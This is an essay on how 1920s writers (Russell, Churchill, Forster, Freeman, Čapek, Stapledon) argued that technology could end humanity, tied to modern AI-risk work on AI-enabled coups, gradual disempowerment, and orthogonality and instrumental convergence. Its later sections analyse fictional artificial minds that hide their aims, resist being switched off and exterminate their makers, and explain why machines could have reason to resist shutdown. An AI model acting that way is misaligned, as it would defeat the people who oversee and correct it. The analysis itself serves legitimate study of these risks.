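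The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad stated the argument most neatly, in the last pages of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He asks whether minds could go on progressing for ever. He defines progress as perpetual if the total value of history so far never falls and, after any moment, eventually rises. Such progress could slow down and approach a ceiling without ever stopping. Broad finds no logical objection to it and doubts that physics rules it out, because living things may have time to adapt even if usable energy slowly runs out.

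Broad thinks the nearest obstacle is that people's knowledge has grown unevenly. They know a great deal about inorganic matter, very little about living things, and almost nothing scientific about minds and societies. One danger is that people will change their surroundings faster than their bodies can adapt, and will degenerate as a result. The more obvious danger is that physics gives them the means to destroy life on a vast scale, while their emotions and crude institutions make them likely to do it. Broad says that better institutions are useless without better emotions, so psychologists would have to learn how to change people's emotions and how to persuade them to accept the treatment. He declines to predict whether this will happen in time, but adds that "physics and death have a long start over psychology and life".

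Broad and Russell agree about the danger but disagree about psychology. Broad thinks it could make people fit to use their power, while Russell sees it as another kind of power, which rulers will get first. Russell's view is more convincing, because the skill that calms an angry crowd can also stir one up, and he had noticed that American advertisers were already hiring psychologists to produce irrational beliefs. Psychological knowledge helps only if decent people apply it, and Broad does not say who would.

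Henri Bergson, the best-known French philosopher of the period, describes tools as artificial organs in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932). He argues that coal and oil have suddenly given humanity an enormous body, but its soul has stayed the same size and is too weak to guide it. He did not think any science could close this gap by itself. He also believed that war comes naturally to a tool-making animal, because others can take its tools and hunting grounds. He expected that science would soon let one country wipe out another by some secret process.

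Bergson blamed this on how people used machines, not on the machines themselves. People had used them to make luxuries while millions went hungry, and could choose differently. Sailors once risked their lives for pepper and cloves that any grocer now sells for pennies, so a craving that looks permanent can fade. He hoped for a great mystic whose example would draw others towards a simpler life and a love of all humanity. Failing that, he thought psychical research might prove that people survive death, and so make their present pleasures seem less important. A society can't easily plan for a mystic to appear, but Bergson at least saw that wisdom involves a change in what people want, and that they can learn a great deal about their minds without that change.

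### Weapons that could end the species

Winston Churchill made the argument about weapons in *Shall we all commit suicide?*, a magazine essay of September 1924. The essay covers pilotless aircraft, chemical and biological weapons, and a bomb the size of an orange (Churchill, 1924). Churchill thought the danger was new. The full text, which he reprinted in *Thoughts and Adventures* (1932), begins with the Stone Age, when people were too scarce, too well hidden and too poorly armed to exterminate each other. Later armies were hard to feed and quarrelled among themselves. By the twentieth century, states had overcome most of these limits, and Churchill argued that mankind now had the tools for its own extermination "without having improved appreciably in virtue or enjoying wiser guidance".

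Churchill's evidence was the campaign that the Allies had planned for 1919. It would have used thousands of aeroplanes, vehicles to carry a quarter of a million men across country, and a gas that only a secret mask could stop. The armistice cancelled the campaign, but every war office kept its notes. Churchill expected further weapons, including deliberately spread plague and anthrax, explosives flown to a city under wireless control, and a bomb the size of an orange with the force of a thousand tons of cordite. These were good predictions, though some historians call the alarm of these years a panic. Germany launched pilotless flying bombs at London in 1944. The plutonium core of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki was about the size of an orange, though the whole device weighed more than four tonnes.

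Churchill is less consistent about extinction. He says that humanity can "unfailingly" exterminate itself, then predicts that a war between equally matched sides would immeasurably reduce the human race, which implies that some people would survive. If only one side had a decisive weapon, he expects that side to enslave the other. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), supporters of the League of Nations distributed over 250,000 copies of the essay in the United States within two weeks. The society calls it the first result of Churchill's friendship with the Oxford scientist Frederick Lindemann, so *Daedalus* was probably not its only source.

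In his second volume, *Callinicus*, Haldane (1925) took a calmer view of most weapons and defended gas warfare. The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) reports his general principle that every more effective weapon makes war less inhumane. He made an exception for atomic energy, and Ptak (2020) notes that the book mentions a possible weapon much like an atomic bomb. If people could use the forces inside the atom, Haldane wrote, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. He thought they were very unlikely to succeed, because nobody could build apparatus small enough to work on a nucleus. In *Daedalus* he had also doubted that induced radioactivity would ever be profitable. Physicists discovered nuclear fission thirteen years after *Callinicus* came out.

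### Whether wisdom needs a measure

The claim that power grows faster than wisdom suggests that the two can be measured and compared. Power is fairly easy to measure, for example in tons of explosive, but wisdom is not, and the writers of the 1920s mostly judged it by the latest war. Someone who judged it by the abolition of slavery, or by the long fall in European murder rates since the Middle Ages, would reach a different conclusion.

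The argument doesn't need the graph. In the lectures printed as *The Impact of Science on Society*, Russell (1953) describes a race between human skill about means and human folly about ends, and says that ignorance and incompetence have kept the species alive so far. This version drops the claim that rulers are mostly evil and requires only enough folly to make a disaster possible each year, and weapons that make the disaster final. If the yearly chance of disaster stays at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. People could be as wise as their grandparents and still be unlikely to last. To survive for long, they have to keep lowering the yearly risk even as new weapons raise it.

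Schiller, Broad and Bergson doubted that people could lower the risk without becoming better people. Haldane thought fear might be enough to lower it, and Russell hoped a change in who held power would do so.

### One world authority

Russell's hope in *Icarus* is grim. He argues that science keeps increasing the efficient size of an organisation, and the planet is finite, so one organisation could eventually run everything. He thought one group, "say the United States", would gain this control by defeating the others, and that its rule would begin as a tyranny. After half a dozen failed revolts, the losers would give up. The rulers, with no competitors left, would become lazier and milder, and democracy might slowly return. In his last sentence, he wonders whether the collapse of civilisation would be preferable to this outcome, given how sterile the Roman Empire was.

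A single authority would remove the rivalry on which most of Russell's argument depends, but also every outside check on the winner. Russell relies on rulers growing gentle once they feel safe, yet a few pages later he explains how they could make their subjects obedient by injection. Rulers with that method could feel safe and still have no reason to give up any power. A tyranny that nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe. The choice is then between a risk that recurs every year while rivals compete and one large gamble on the character of whoever wins.

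Russell's plan came close to being tested between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He urged Western governments to make the Soviet Union accept international control, by threatening war if necessary. American leaders never used the monopoly to impose a world government, which counts a little against his low opinion of rulers and also left no one to carry out his plan. When both sides had hydrogen bombs, he changed his mind about the means, and in 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto asking governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

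### Treaties, luck and Russell's odds

Governments also tried weapons treaties, a more modest measure than a world state. Before the First World War they had agreed at The Hague to renounce projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas. The Spectator's *This Week's Books* (1925) quotes Haldane as saying that this rule prohibited tear gas, which he called the most humane weapon ever invented, but allowed armies to release poison gas from cylinders on the ground. The better-drafted Geneva Protocol, which governments signed in June 1925, banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war however an army delivered them. It did not ban making these weapons, and many governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

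Italy ratified the protocol and then used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. In the Second World War the European powers held large stocks of gas but hardly used them on each other's armies. Unlike the Ethiopians, those armies could retaliate in kind, so fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to prevent gas attacks. This partly supports Haldane, since people restrained themselves without any improvement in their characters. But the restraint protected those who were already strong, as Russell would have expected.

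The nuclear record is similar. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, despite bitter hostility between governments that had thousands of them. Some of this was luck. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

In a magazine interview in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. A 25 per cent chance of lasting 37 years implies a risk of about 3.7 per cent a year. If that rate had continued, humanity would have had about a 9 per cent chance of reaching 2026.

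Humanity's survival is evidence against Russell's forecast, but it is far from conclusive. A forecast of a 90 per cent chance of reaching 2000 would have given survival only 3.6 times the probability that Russell did. Survival is also the only outcome anyone could have observed afterwards, because extinction would have left nobody to record it. The lack of smaller nuclear wars is better evidence, because they would have left survivors. Russell's clearer mistake was to treat nuclear war and extinction as nearly the same event, since even a very large war might have spared some people in distant countries.

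### Human purposes and machine purposes

In Russell's argument, the tools do exactly what their owners want, but the owners want the wrong things. This problem is distinct from misalignment, which perfect obedience would solve, and obedience would make it worse. Russell's gland injections were a way to make people obedient, and an AI system might obey without injections.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did that work, a head of state or the head of an AI company might need very few people. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, or if a small group has sole use of the most capable ones. Russell anticipated the conclusion and much of the reasoning in his account of leaders and their docile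 followers, but he did not foresee that leaders might be able to do without followers.

The comparison with AI races is looser. Present-day writers usually attribute these races to fear, arguing that each company or government would accept a slower pace if it could trust the others to slow down too. Russell's businessmen enjoy the contest and would turn down a profitable merger to keep it going. Inspections can reassure competitors who are afraid, but they don't give those who want to win a reason to slow down. Real competitors probably have both motives.

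A modern argument also challenges Russell's hope that one power would win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rival states would see any attempt at sole control of highly advanced AI as a threat to their survival and would sabotage it. If so, such an attempt might start the war that Russell wanted to prevent.

A race can also connect the two arguments, since developers in a hurry have less time to find out what goals their systems are pursuing. Putting all development under one authority would give them more time, but it would also give that authority the power that Davidson and colleagues fear. They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and having outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. The outside checks are essential because a developer who wanted such power would have no motive to train its systems to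 refuse, which is the same reasoning Russell applied to his physiologists.

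## The argument that dependence on machines wastes human ability

Russell feared that people with bad purposes would get better tools. The English novelist E. M. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, had already imagined a disaster that could happen without bad purposes. People rely on machines because machines help them, and eventually can't manage without them. The argument has five steps.

1. A machine does some task better or more cheaply than people, so they leave it to the machine.
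2. They stop practising the task and stop teaching it.
3. Eventually nobody can do it, or tell whether the machine is doing it properly.
4. Meanwhile people arrange the rest of their lives around the machine, so they cannot switch it off.
5. A fault that would once have been a nuisance is now a catastrophe.

The first two steps happen all the time and usually do no harm. Few people in rich countries can light a fire without matches or a lighter, and hardly any of them suffer for it. The third step is harder to establish, because a few specialists may be enough to preserve a skill. The fifth step holds only if the machine has no substitute and people have no time to find one.

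### Forster's Machine

In Forster's story, people live underground, each alone in a small six-sided room. Buttons bring them food, music, baths and conversation, all supplied by a worldwide system called the Machine. Its builders left full directions, but each of their successors learned only a portion, and by the time of the story there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The cause is specialisation more than laziness, because the better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours'.

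People also lose the means of checking what they believe. Everyone thinks the surface of the earth is lifeless. The authorities abolish the respirators that visitors to the surface need, and lecturers who used them to research the sea now compile their talks from earlier ones, which they find just as stimulating. One lecturer recommends tenth-hand ideas. When a young man, Kuno, climbs out through an old ventilation shaft and sees a woman living on the surface, his mother, Vashti, decides he is mad.

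The Mending Apparatus repairs everything else. It closes the hole Kuno made and drags him back underground with long white worm-like tubes. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* treats this as an early picture of a machine that maintains itself. Years later, gasping noises spoil the recorded music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee, but the Central Committee accepts complaints only through the first committee. People get used to the noises, and then to stinking bathwater and mouldy artificial fruit. One night beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and the Committee of the Mending Apparatus admits that the apparatus itself needs repair.

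The best idea in the story is the failure of the repair system itself. While that system works, it fixes ordinary faults. Once it fails, every later fault remains, and the faults accumulate until something essential stops. By then it is too late for people to learn how the machine works. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study the central power station, which is in France. Communications fail without warning, followed by the light and the air.

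Catastrophe comes easily in Forster's story because the world has only one Machine, with no spare and no engineers. Real societies have many separate systems and people whose job is to fix them. The story is more persuasive about how people come to tolerate a slow decline, since each fault is small and complaining achieves nothing.

The story also does not end in extinction. The authorities punish offenders by expelling them to the surface, which everyone assumes is fatal, but Kuno says that he has met people living there and expects them to survive. The Machine is not clearly misaligned either. People have lost control of it, and Kuno complains that they "cannot make it do our will now", but Forster gives it no plan of its own. The Central Committee only announces changes, which come from a pressure nobody can trace.

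### Freeman's castaways

R. Austin Freeman, a doctor better known for his detective stories, presented a similar argument as social science in *Social Decay and Regeneration* (1921). He calls machinery an "independent entity governed by its own laws". He argues that an inventor can only take the next step from what people already know, so inventions arrive whether or not anyone needs them. Manufacturers then have a reason to get rid of workers, whose movements never quite match the machine's speed. Freeman concludes that machines are turning a skilled population into an unskilled one. He understates how much choice people have, since there are usually many possible next steps and somebody has to pay for the one an inventor takes.

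Freeman imagines a shipload of emigrants stranded on a fertile island. Before machinery, he says, most of them would have been farmers and craftsmen, who could have rebuilt their way of life within weeks. A modern party would consist of clerks, shop assistants and factory hands, and the workers from a boot factory could not make a boot. As evidence of what people could do before machinery, he cites the *Antelope*, wrecked in the Pelew Islands in the Pacific in 1783. Its company of fifty built a schooner in three months, sailed it to Macao and sold it for seven hundred Spanish dollars.

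The examples are weaker than he thinks. Sailors on a wooden ship had to know how to repair one. He also says the Pilgrims, who reached America on the *Mayflower* in 1620, rapidly established a community as cultured as England. But about half of them died in the first winter, and the survivors relied on help from the local Wampanoag people. In any case, the test measures what people can do when cut off from everyone else, which matters only if they are likely to be cut off.

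Freeman thought that dependence on machines had made society more fragile. A complete submarine blockade would have starved Britain in the First World War, but in the sixteenth century only sailors would have noticed it. He predicted that a general transport strike would end in "a chaos of ruin and starvation", whereas the coachmen of an earlier age would have needed town criers to announce their strike. In May 1926 British railwaymen, dockers and other transport workers stopped work together for nine days, but soldiers and volunteers moved the food and society did not collapse. The strike was short, and the government had spent months preparing, but it shows that people can improvise more than Freeman allowed.

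Freeman explains the fourth step better than Forster does. A man whose income rises slowly from £200 a year to £800 gets used to each increase and feels no richer. If his income then falls back to £200, he is poor, although he once lived comfortably on that amount. Freeman says faster travel works the same way. People spread their lives over longer distances until they have no more leisure than before, but they can no longer do without the trains.

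Freeman thought loss of skill also made people passive. He argued that workers who never finish a whole object come to expect "the management" to arrange everything, and then the state. His example is the housing shortage after the war, which officials blamed on a lack of bricks although there was plenty of clay. But a country that has built few houses for four years will be short of them however skilled its people are. Freeman disliked socialism and was too ready to see it as a symptom of this passivity.

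H. Stafford Hatfield's *Automaton, or The Future of the Mechanical Man* (1928), a volume in the To-day and To-morrow series, belongs on the other side of this argument. Its modern publisher, Ramble House, describes it as hopeful about a world improved by robotic servants. *The machine man of 1925*, a chapter on machines in the series, contrasts contributors who worried about dehumanising mass production with those who expected machines to free people to think, and notes that Hatfield raised the possibility of a "mechanical brain".

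Hatfield also thought that some work would stay with people. Alembic Rare Books' *The Difficulty Would be Stupendous* quotes him on machines that read print and handwriting: "The difficulty would be stupendous; I should say insuperable." He called the problem of machines typing from dictation insoluble, and doubted that a traffic signal could tell a man from a car. Machines now do all of these things. His mistakes are a reason to be less confident that some work will always be left to keep people skilled.

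### Inherited decline and lost skill

Forster and Freeman both mix two claims that should be kept separate. One is that machines make people biologically weaker from one generation to the next. The other is that people and institutions lose skills they no longer use.

The biological claim comes in several forms. One of Butler's Erewhonians worried that people's bodies would become rudimentary, and *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* reports that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. But children do not inherit the muscle weakness that their parents develop from lack of exercise. A population can lose an ability through genetic change once that ability stops mattering for survival, but this normally takes far longer than the roughly six generations between the first factories and Freeman's book.

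Freeman relied mainly on eugenic ideas. He compared society to yeast, which produces alcohol until the alcohol kills it. In his view, kindness had kept "unfit" people alive for centuries, and factory work then brought them together in towns, where they multiplied and gained political power. He conceded that "We have no adequate data" on whether the population had already deteriorated, but argued that it was certain to do so because the less intelligent had a higher birth rate. The rise in test scores is evidence against his view as well as Schiller's.

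His only set of figures points to living conditions rather than heredity. In 1896 the average death rate was 23.5 per thousand in six Lancashire factory towns and 9.3 in six towns he calls rural. Smoke and crowding could easily produce such a gap without any change in heredity, and two of his rural towns were the seaside resorts of Blackpool and Lytham.

In Forster's story, officials kill babies who look likely to be strong, and they refuse Kuno permission to become a father. Such selective breeding could change a population, but it is a policy, not an effect of using machines. Kuno regains considerable strength by walking up and down a railway platform and practising holding out a pillow, so lack of exercise must cause much of the weakness in the story.

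The claim about skill does not depend on this biology. An institution loses a skill when the people who have it retire, even if none of them forgets it. American weapons engineers discovered this around 2000, when they needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, used in some nuclear warheads. They had few records, and almost all the experts had left. The rebuilt process did not work properly until the engineers found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. The original makers had not known this, so even full directions, like those that Forster's builders left, would have omitted it. The engineers recovered the skill after several years because they still had laboratories, salaries and electricity, all of which Forster's people had lost at once.

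### When nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with the same scenario as Forster, in which people hand over tasks until they depend on machines they can no longer check.

Forster's people lose control because they no longer know how anything works. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence even if they kept every skill they have, because nobody would need to pay for those skills. Forster's catastrophe also depends on the Machine breaking down, so a better repair system would have prevented it. The loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* can happen while the machines work perfectly.

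Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do the work, produce the tax revenue and keep order, people have less leverage when they vote or protest. They make a similar argument about culture, which AI systems could increasingly produce and spread. Losses of influence in these areas also reinforce each other, since rich companies that employ hardly anyone could use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them. People could lose power this way without anyone using AI to seize it, which is the danger that worries Davidson and colleagues.

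Kuno comes close to the idea when he says of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". But in the story the Machine still exists to look after people, and it keeps feeding them for as long as it can.

Freeman got further with the economics. He argued that mass production employs everybody only while a country can export the surplus, and that countries cannot all do this at once. He concluded that automation would push people out of production, and asked what other occupation there was for them. But he feared organised workers mainly because they could bring the country to a halt, which they could do only because industry needed them. He did not notice that full automation would remove this threat, along with most of the workers' bargaining power.

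One weakness of the modern argument is that democracies treat many pensioners well even though they do no paid work. Voters could also tax AI companies and share out the money while they still have power. But pensioners have votes and younger relatives whose work the economy needs, and most workers expect to be old one day. It is unclear how well anyone's rights would last if nobody's work were needed. Governments that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence. Many of them are not very accountable to their citizens, though Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

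### What happens to skills in practice

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

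A fall of a fifth in three months is alarming if loss of skill caused it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided before. Other explanations, such as tiredness or a different mix of patients, are therefore hard to dismiss.

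Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising instrument failures. This partly supports the third step of the argument, because the ability to notice that something has gone wrong seems to fade sooner than the ability to fly.

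Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, though about learning skills rather than losing them. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without, and were not significantly faster. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than the control group in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed this harm, which suggests that the effect depends a good deal on how people design and use the tool.

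None of these studies can show that a civilisation would fail. They follow individuals for hours or months, in places where colleagues, teachers and textbooks are still available. The studies would overstate the danger if a society kept a few experts in practice while everyone else forgot. If it stopped training beginners, the damage would appear only when the last experts retired, long after any of these studies had ended. In 2015 the United States Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, in case satellite navigation failed. The country's academy for merchant officers had never stopped teaching navigation by the stars.

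## The argument that made minds will have purposes of their own

Karel Čapek and Olaf Stapledon wrote about artificial beings whose aims clash with those of their makers, whereas the weapons Russell feared obey their owners and Forster's Machine has no plan. This brings Čapek's and Stapledon's stories closer to misalignment than anything else from the period. In both, the beings are made of living tissue, with no computers involved, and they exterminate their makers.

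### How the robots come to revolt

Čapek's *R.U.R.* takes place on an island where a company manufactures artificial workers from a substance that behaves like living matter. Old Rossum, who discovered the substance, wanted to make a real human being to prove that God was unnecessary. After ten years he produced one that lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, then left out everything a worker doesn't need, such as happiness and playing the piano.

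1. The company makes robots with excellent memories, high intelligence and almost no wants. When the manager, Domin, offers to have his robot typist cut open, she says only that she would "cease to move".
2. A robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, so factories must buy robots or go bankrupt.
3. Robots feel almost no pain and carelessly damage themselves, so Dr Gall, the head of research, works on giving them nerves for pain.
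4. Gall later makes a few hundred robots more irritable, in secret. Domin's wife, Helena, has begged him to give them souls, because she hopes that robots who are more like people won't hate them.
5. Workers riot and smash robots, and people give the robots guns to fight back. Governments then start buying robot armies.
6. Robots in Le Havre found a union, which orders all robots to kill mankind and go back to work.
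7. The managers decide to trade the secret formula for making robots for their own lives, but Helena burnt both copies that morning.

The robots then kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

### Whose fault it was

The managers spend much of their last hour arguing about who is to blame. Bolton (2024) points out in *Prove You're Not a Robot* that Čapek lets different characters explain events without favouring any of them. Some of their explanations are better than others, though.

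Gall blames his own design, saying that the robots he altered became aware of their strength and began to hate people. Busman, the commercial director, replies that Gall altered only one robot in a million, too few to matter. He blames the sheer number of robots, which depended on demand.

Busman's arithmetic misses the point, because a revolt needs only a few organisers. Radius, who leads the attack on the island, is one of Gall's altered robots. Another is Damon, Gall's best, whom a firm bought for use in Le Havre, where the robots form their first union. The first English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), leaves Damon out, so English audiences did not get this clue. The millions of unaltered robots may not have needed to hate humans to join the revolt. Robot soldiers had already massacred more than 700,000 civilians on a human commander's orders, and a worker built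 to obey might obey Radius just as readily.

Gall's explanation is incomplete too. Years before he altered anything, robots occasionally had fits in which they smashed whatever they were holding or stood still and ground their teeth. The company called this "robot cramp", blamed a production fault and scrapped the affected robots. Helena thought it was the soul. The managers had this warning ten years before the revolt, but they kept selling robots without knowing what caused the fits.

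The pain nerves are a more interesting design failure than the irritability, because any sensible manufacturer might have added them, without secrecy or the influence of a sentimental wife. Gall wants them "for good industrial reasons", since a robot that feels pain will keep its hand out of the machinery. But a robot that avoids damage also has a motive to avoid being scrapped. The typist doesn't mind the idea of being cut open. Ten years later in the story, in the 1923 version, Radius sweats with fear when Gall tells him that the stamping mill will grind him to powder.

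The company's failure to cut production resembles Butler's argument about competition. In the 1923 English text of Čapek's play, universities petition the company to make fewer robots because women have stopped having children. The shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and Gall thinks people would stone anyone who called for a halt. Busman says that every greedy little order added a pebble to the avalanche.

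The company deserves more blame than this suggests. Butler's factory owner falls behind if he gives up machines, but Rossum's company is the only one that can make robots, so it could have limited sales without losing customers to a rival. Governments might have seized the factory in response, but the managers never tried limiting sales to find out.

The fall in births is the least convincing part of the play. Alquist thinks people have stopped having children because they no longer need to work, and Gall suspects that Nature has taken offence. Neither explains why births would stop everywhere in the world. With no more births, humanity in the play would have died out even if the robots had stayed loyal.

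Failures of control come last and are mostly carelessness. The company has a strict rule that any robot who has a fit is scrapped, but Helena exempts Radius minutes after he tells her, "I wish to be the master of people." During the siege the technical director aims at Radius, and she stops him from firing. To prevent another revolt, Domin plans to open a factory in each country and train each nation's robots to hate those of every other nation. That might stop them from uniting, but he would be deliberately building hatred into heavily armed workers.

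### The burnt formula

The formula was supposed to be the company's final safeguard. Robots wear out after about twenty years and can't have children, so they would die out without it. If they revolted, Domin planned to sail away on a gunboat with the manuscript of the formula and wait a month until the robots begged for terms.

The plan has problems even before Helena burns the formula. The robots have captured the gunboat, and both copies of the formula are in the house. Worst of all, the managers have apparently never told the robots that they depend on it, so the threat of losing it can't deter them. In its manifesto, the robots' union orders them to save the factories and mines, as if these were all they needed, and in the epilogue they can't understand why the machines turn out only shapeless lumps. If they had known, they might have spared Gall, who used to prepare the two crucial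 ingredients. Busman doesn't think of offering them the formula until they have surrounded the house. Once it is gone, he runs out with half a billion in cash instead and dies on the fence that his colleagues have electrified.

Helena's fire also does some good. The managers have just voted to sell the formula to save the thirty or so people on the island, although Domin warns that mankind would then never be free of the robots. By burning the formula, Helena takes away the managers' only chance but limits robot rule to twenty years. Gall and the technical director see this at once, and hope that a few savages on some island will inherit the earth. The robots later search the whole world and find nobody.

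### Stapledon's great brains

Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years. Some of the third species, the Third Men, decide to create a mind far greater than their own. They start with a human egg cell, prevent most of the body and the lower parts of the brain from growing, and stimulate the parts used for thinking. The first brain they grow successfully is twelve feet across. It goes mad and dies after four years.

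Four centuries later they grow another brain in a concrete tower forty feet wide, spreading its cells through rows of pigeon-holes. An electric pump serves as its heart, and a fan drives air through its artificial lungs. The machinery only keeps the brain alive, and human nerve cells do the thinking. Stapledon counts it as the first of a new human species, the Fourth Men. The succession that follows is therefore machine succession only in the broad sense that includes artificial minds.

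The brain takes about sixty years to learn everything the Third Men can teach. It has no instincts except curiosity and a love of making things, and it feels no fear, anger or affection. The scholars assigned to teach it end up running errands for it. They often don't understand these errands, but they hide this from the public because the mystery gives them prestige.

At first the brain takes no interest in the society that feeds it. Then it begins to enjoy solving people's problems, and its solutions are so brilliant that they follow its advice more and more, until it is an autocrat without having seized power. So far this is gradual disempowerment, with an adviser in place of Forster's Machine. The brain despises the people's religion, which reveres living things, but it learns to hide its contempt and use their beliefs for its own purposes.

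In Stapledon's story, after three thousand years the brain has ten thousand more brains built, and for another three thousand their research goes well. When progress stalls, they plan to multiply their numbers a thousandfold and devote the planet's resources to research. They order the slaughter of all useless animals because feeding them uses too many resources, and most of the Third Men rebel.

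The rebels know they can switch the brains off by cutting the cables that power the pumps or by stopping food deliveries. They have had this power for about six thousand years. But the attendants, who are best placed to use it, have given their lives to serving the brains and refuse. The farmers do withhold food, and some of the brains starve. The rest then send out an army they have secretly been developing for centuries. Within months it has killed all the Third Men except a few whom the brains keep in cages for experiments.

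The soldiers are a new variety of the Third Men, bred from unusually suggestible people and controlled by telepathy. They can carry out an order intelligently but can't criticise it. Stapledon describes two opposite dangers. The brains have aims of their own that their makers can't correct, and they win because their soldiers have no aims and simply obey. The soldiers are a biological counterpart to the obedient AI systems that worry Davidson and colleagues.

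### Two modern theses

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two ideas about goals and intelligence their present names. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill in finding ways to get what one wants, and a final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake. For example, a mind could be brilliant at chemistry and care only about collecting stamps.

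The thesis implies that we cannot rely on a sufficiently clever machine to work out what is right and then do it. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or that nobody can build a friendly machine. Some philosophers object that anyone who truly understood what is good would want to pursue it. A defender can reply that a mind may fully understand what others care about without caring about it too.

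A familiar step in the modern argument is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that acquiring resources and staying in operation help with almost any final goal. A machine would then have reason to resist being switched off even if it didn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom's list of such useful subgoals also includes keeping one's present goals and reasoning better.

Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps three others within reach. If the machine's goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that the top-ranked outcome requires the machine to stay on. With 99 outcomes within reach instead of three, the chance is 99 per cent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021, for idealised agents that always choose the best course.

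Real systems do not get their goals at random, and they may plan badly. The thesis describes what a machine would have reason to do, and some goals, such as finishing one small task by noon, give it very little reason to take over anything.

### The robots and the theses

The robots initially combine high intelligence with almost no wants, which seems to illustrate orthogonality. They rebel only after Gall has made some of them more like people. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who would be human, and adds, "Read history." On this view, the safe course is to keep machines as unlike people as possible. Orthogonality implies that this would not be enough, since a machine with inhuman goals could be just as dangerous.

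A few lines in the epilogue come closer to the modern idea. In the year after the massacre, the robots have dug up a billion tons of coal and kept nine million spindles running, and they have no room left for what they have made. Alquist asks whom it is for. Radius says they meant it for future generations of robots, but their manifesto already included an order to return to work as soon as the killing was over. The robots have kept the habit of production after killing the people it once served, much as the AI agent kept going to the place where the coin used to be.

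The second thesis fits the robots less well than Radius's speeches suggest, because their drive for mastery looks more like pride than calculation. When the robots win, he declares, "Who wishes to live must dominate", which treats power as a means of survival. But he pursues it badly. He announces his ambition to Helena while she can still save or scrap him, and invites her to scrap him. Anyone who wanted power as a means to something else would have kept quiet until he was safe. The robots also kill the only people who might have kept their kind going.

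### The brains and the theses

Stapledon's first brain behaves much more as the second thesis predicts. It has no instinctive fear, but it shows "cold caution" whenever something might damage it, because damage would interrupt its research. The later brains acquire resources, hide their plans and prepare for attempts to stop them, all for the sake of knowledge.

Stapledon makes the argument a little less clear by having the brains grow jealous. Stuck in their towers, they come to resent their servants' freedom to move about and make love, and begin to treat them unjustly. But the war doesn't depend on jealousy, because the Third Men would not give up their animals and leisure, which used resources the brains wanted for research.

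At first the brains also support orthogonality, since they are geniuses who care only about knowledge. The end of the episode seems to contradict this. After conquering the Earth they are no nearer to understanding it, so they torture their captives for thousands of years, hoping to learn how to build a better brain. They slowly notice that the captives value love, art and bodily life as firmly as the brains value knowledge. They conclude that their worst fault is "the limitation of their insight into values". This could suggest that a great enough intelligence will eventually discover what matters.

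That reading is only partly right, because the discovery doesn't change what the brains want. They reason that "It is our nature to care most for knowing", that full knowledge needs minds with a broader range of feeling, and that they should therefore create such minds and enjoy the results at second hand. They use their surviving captives as raw material. The ending is therefore better evidence for orthogonality than the beginning, because the brains now know what other people care about and still care most about knowing.

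Stapledon does limit the thesis in another way. If the deepest knowledge requires bodies and affections, a mind that cares only for knowledge can never reach the highest intelligence, so not every goal is compatible with it. This limit depends on his assumption that values are there to be perceived, much as colours are. Even if he is right, it offers little protection, because the brains were well below that level when they conquered the planet.

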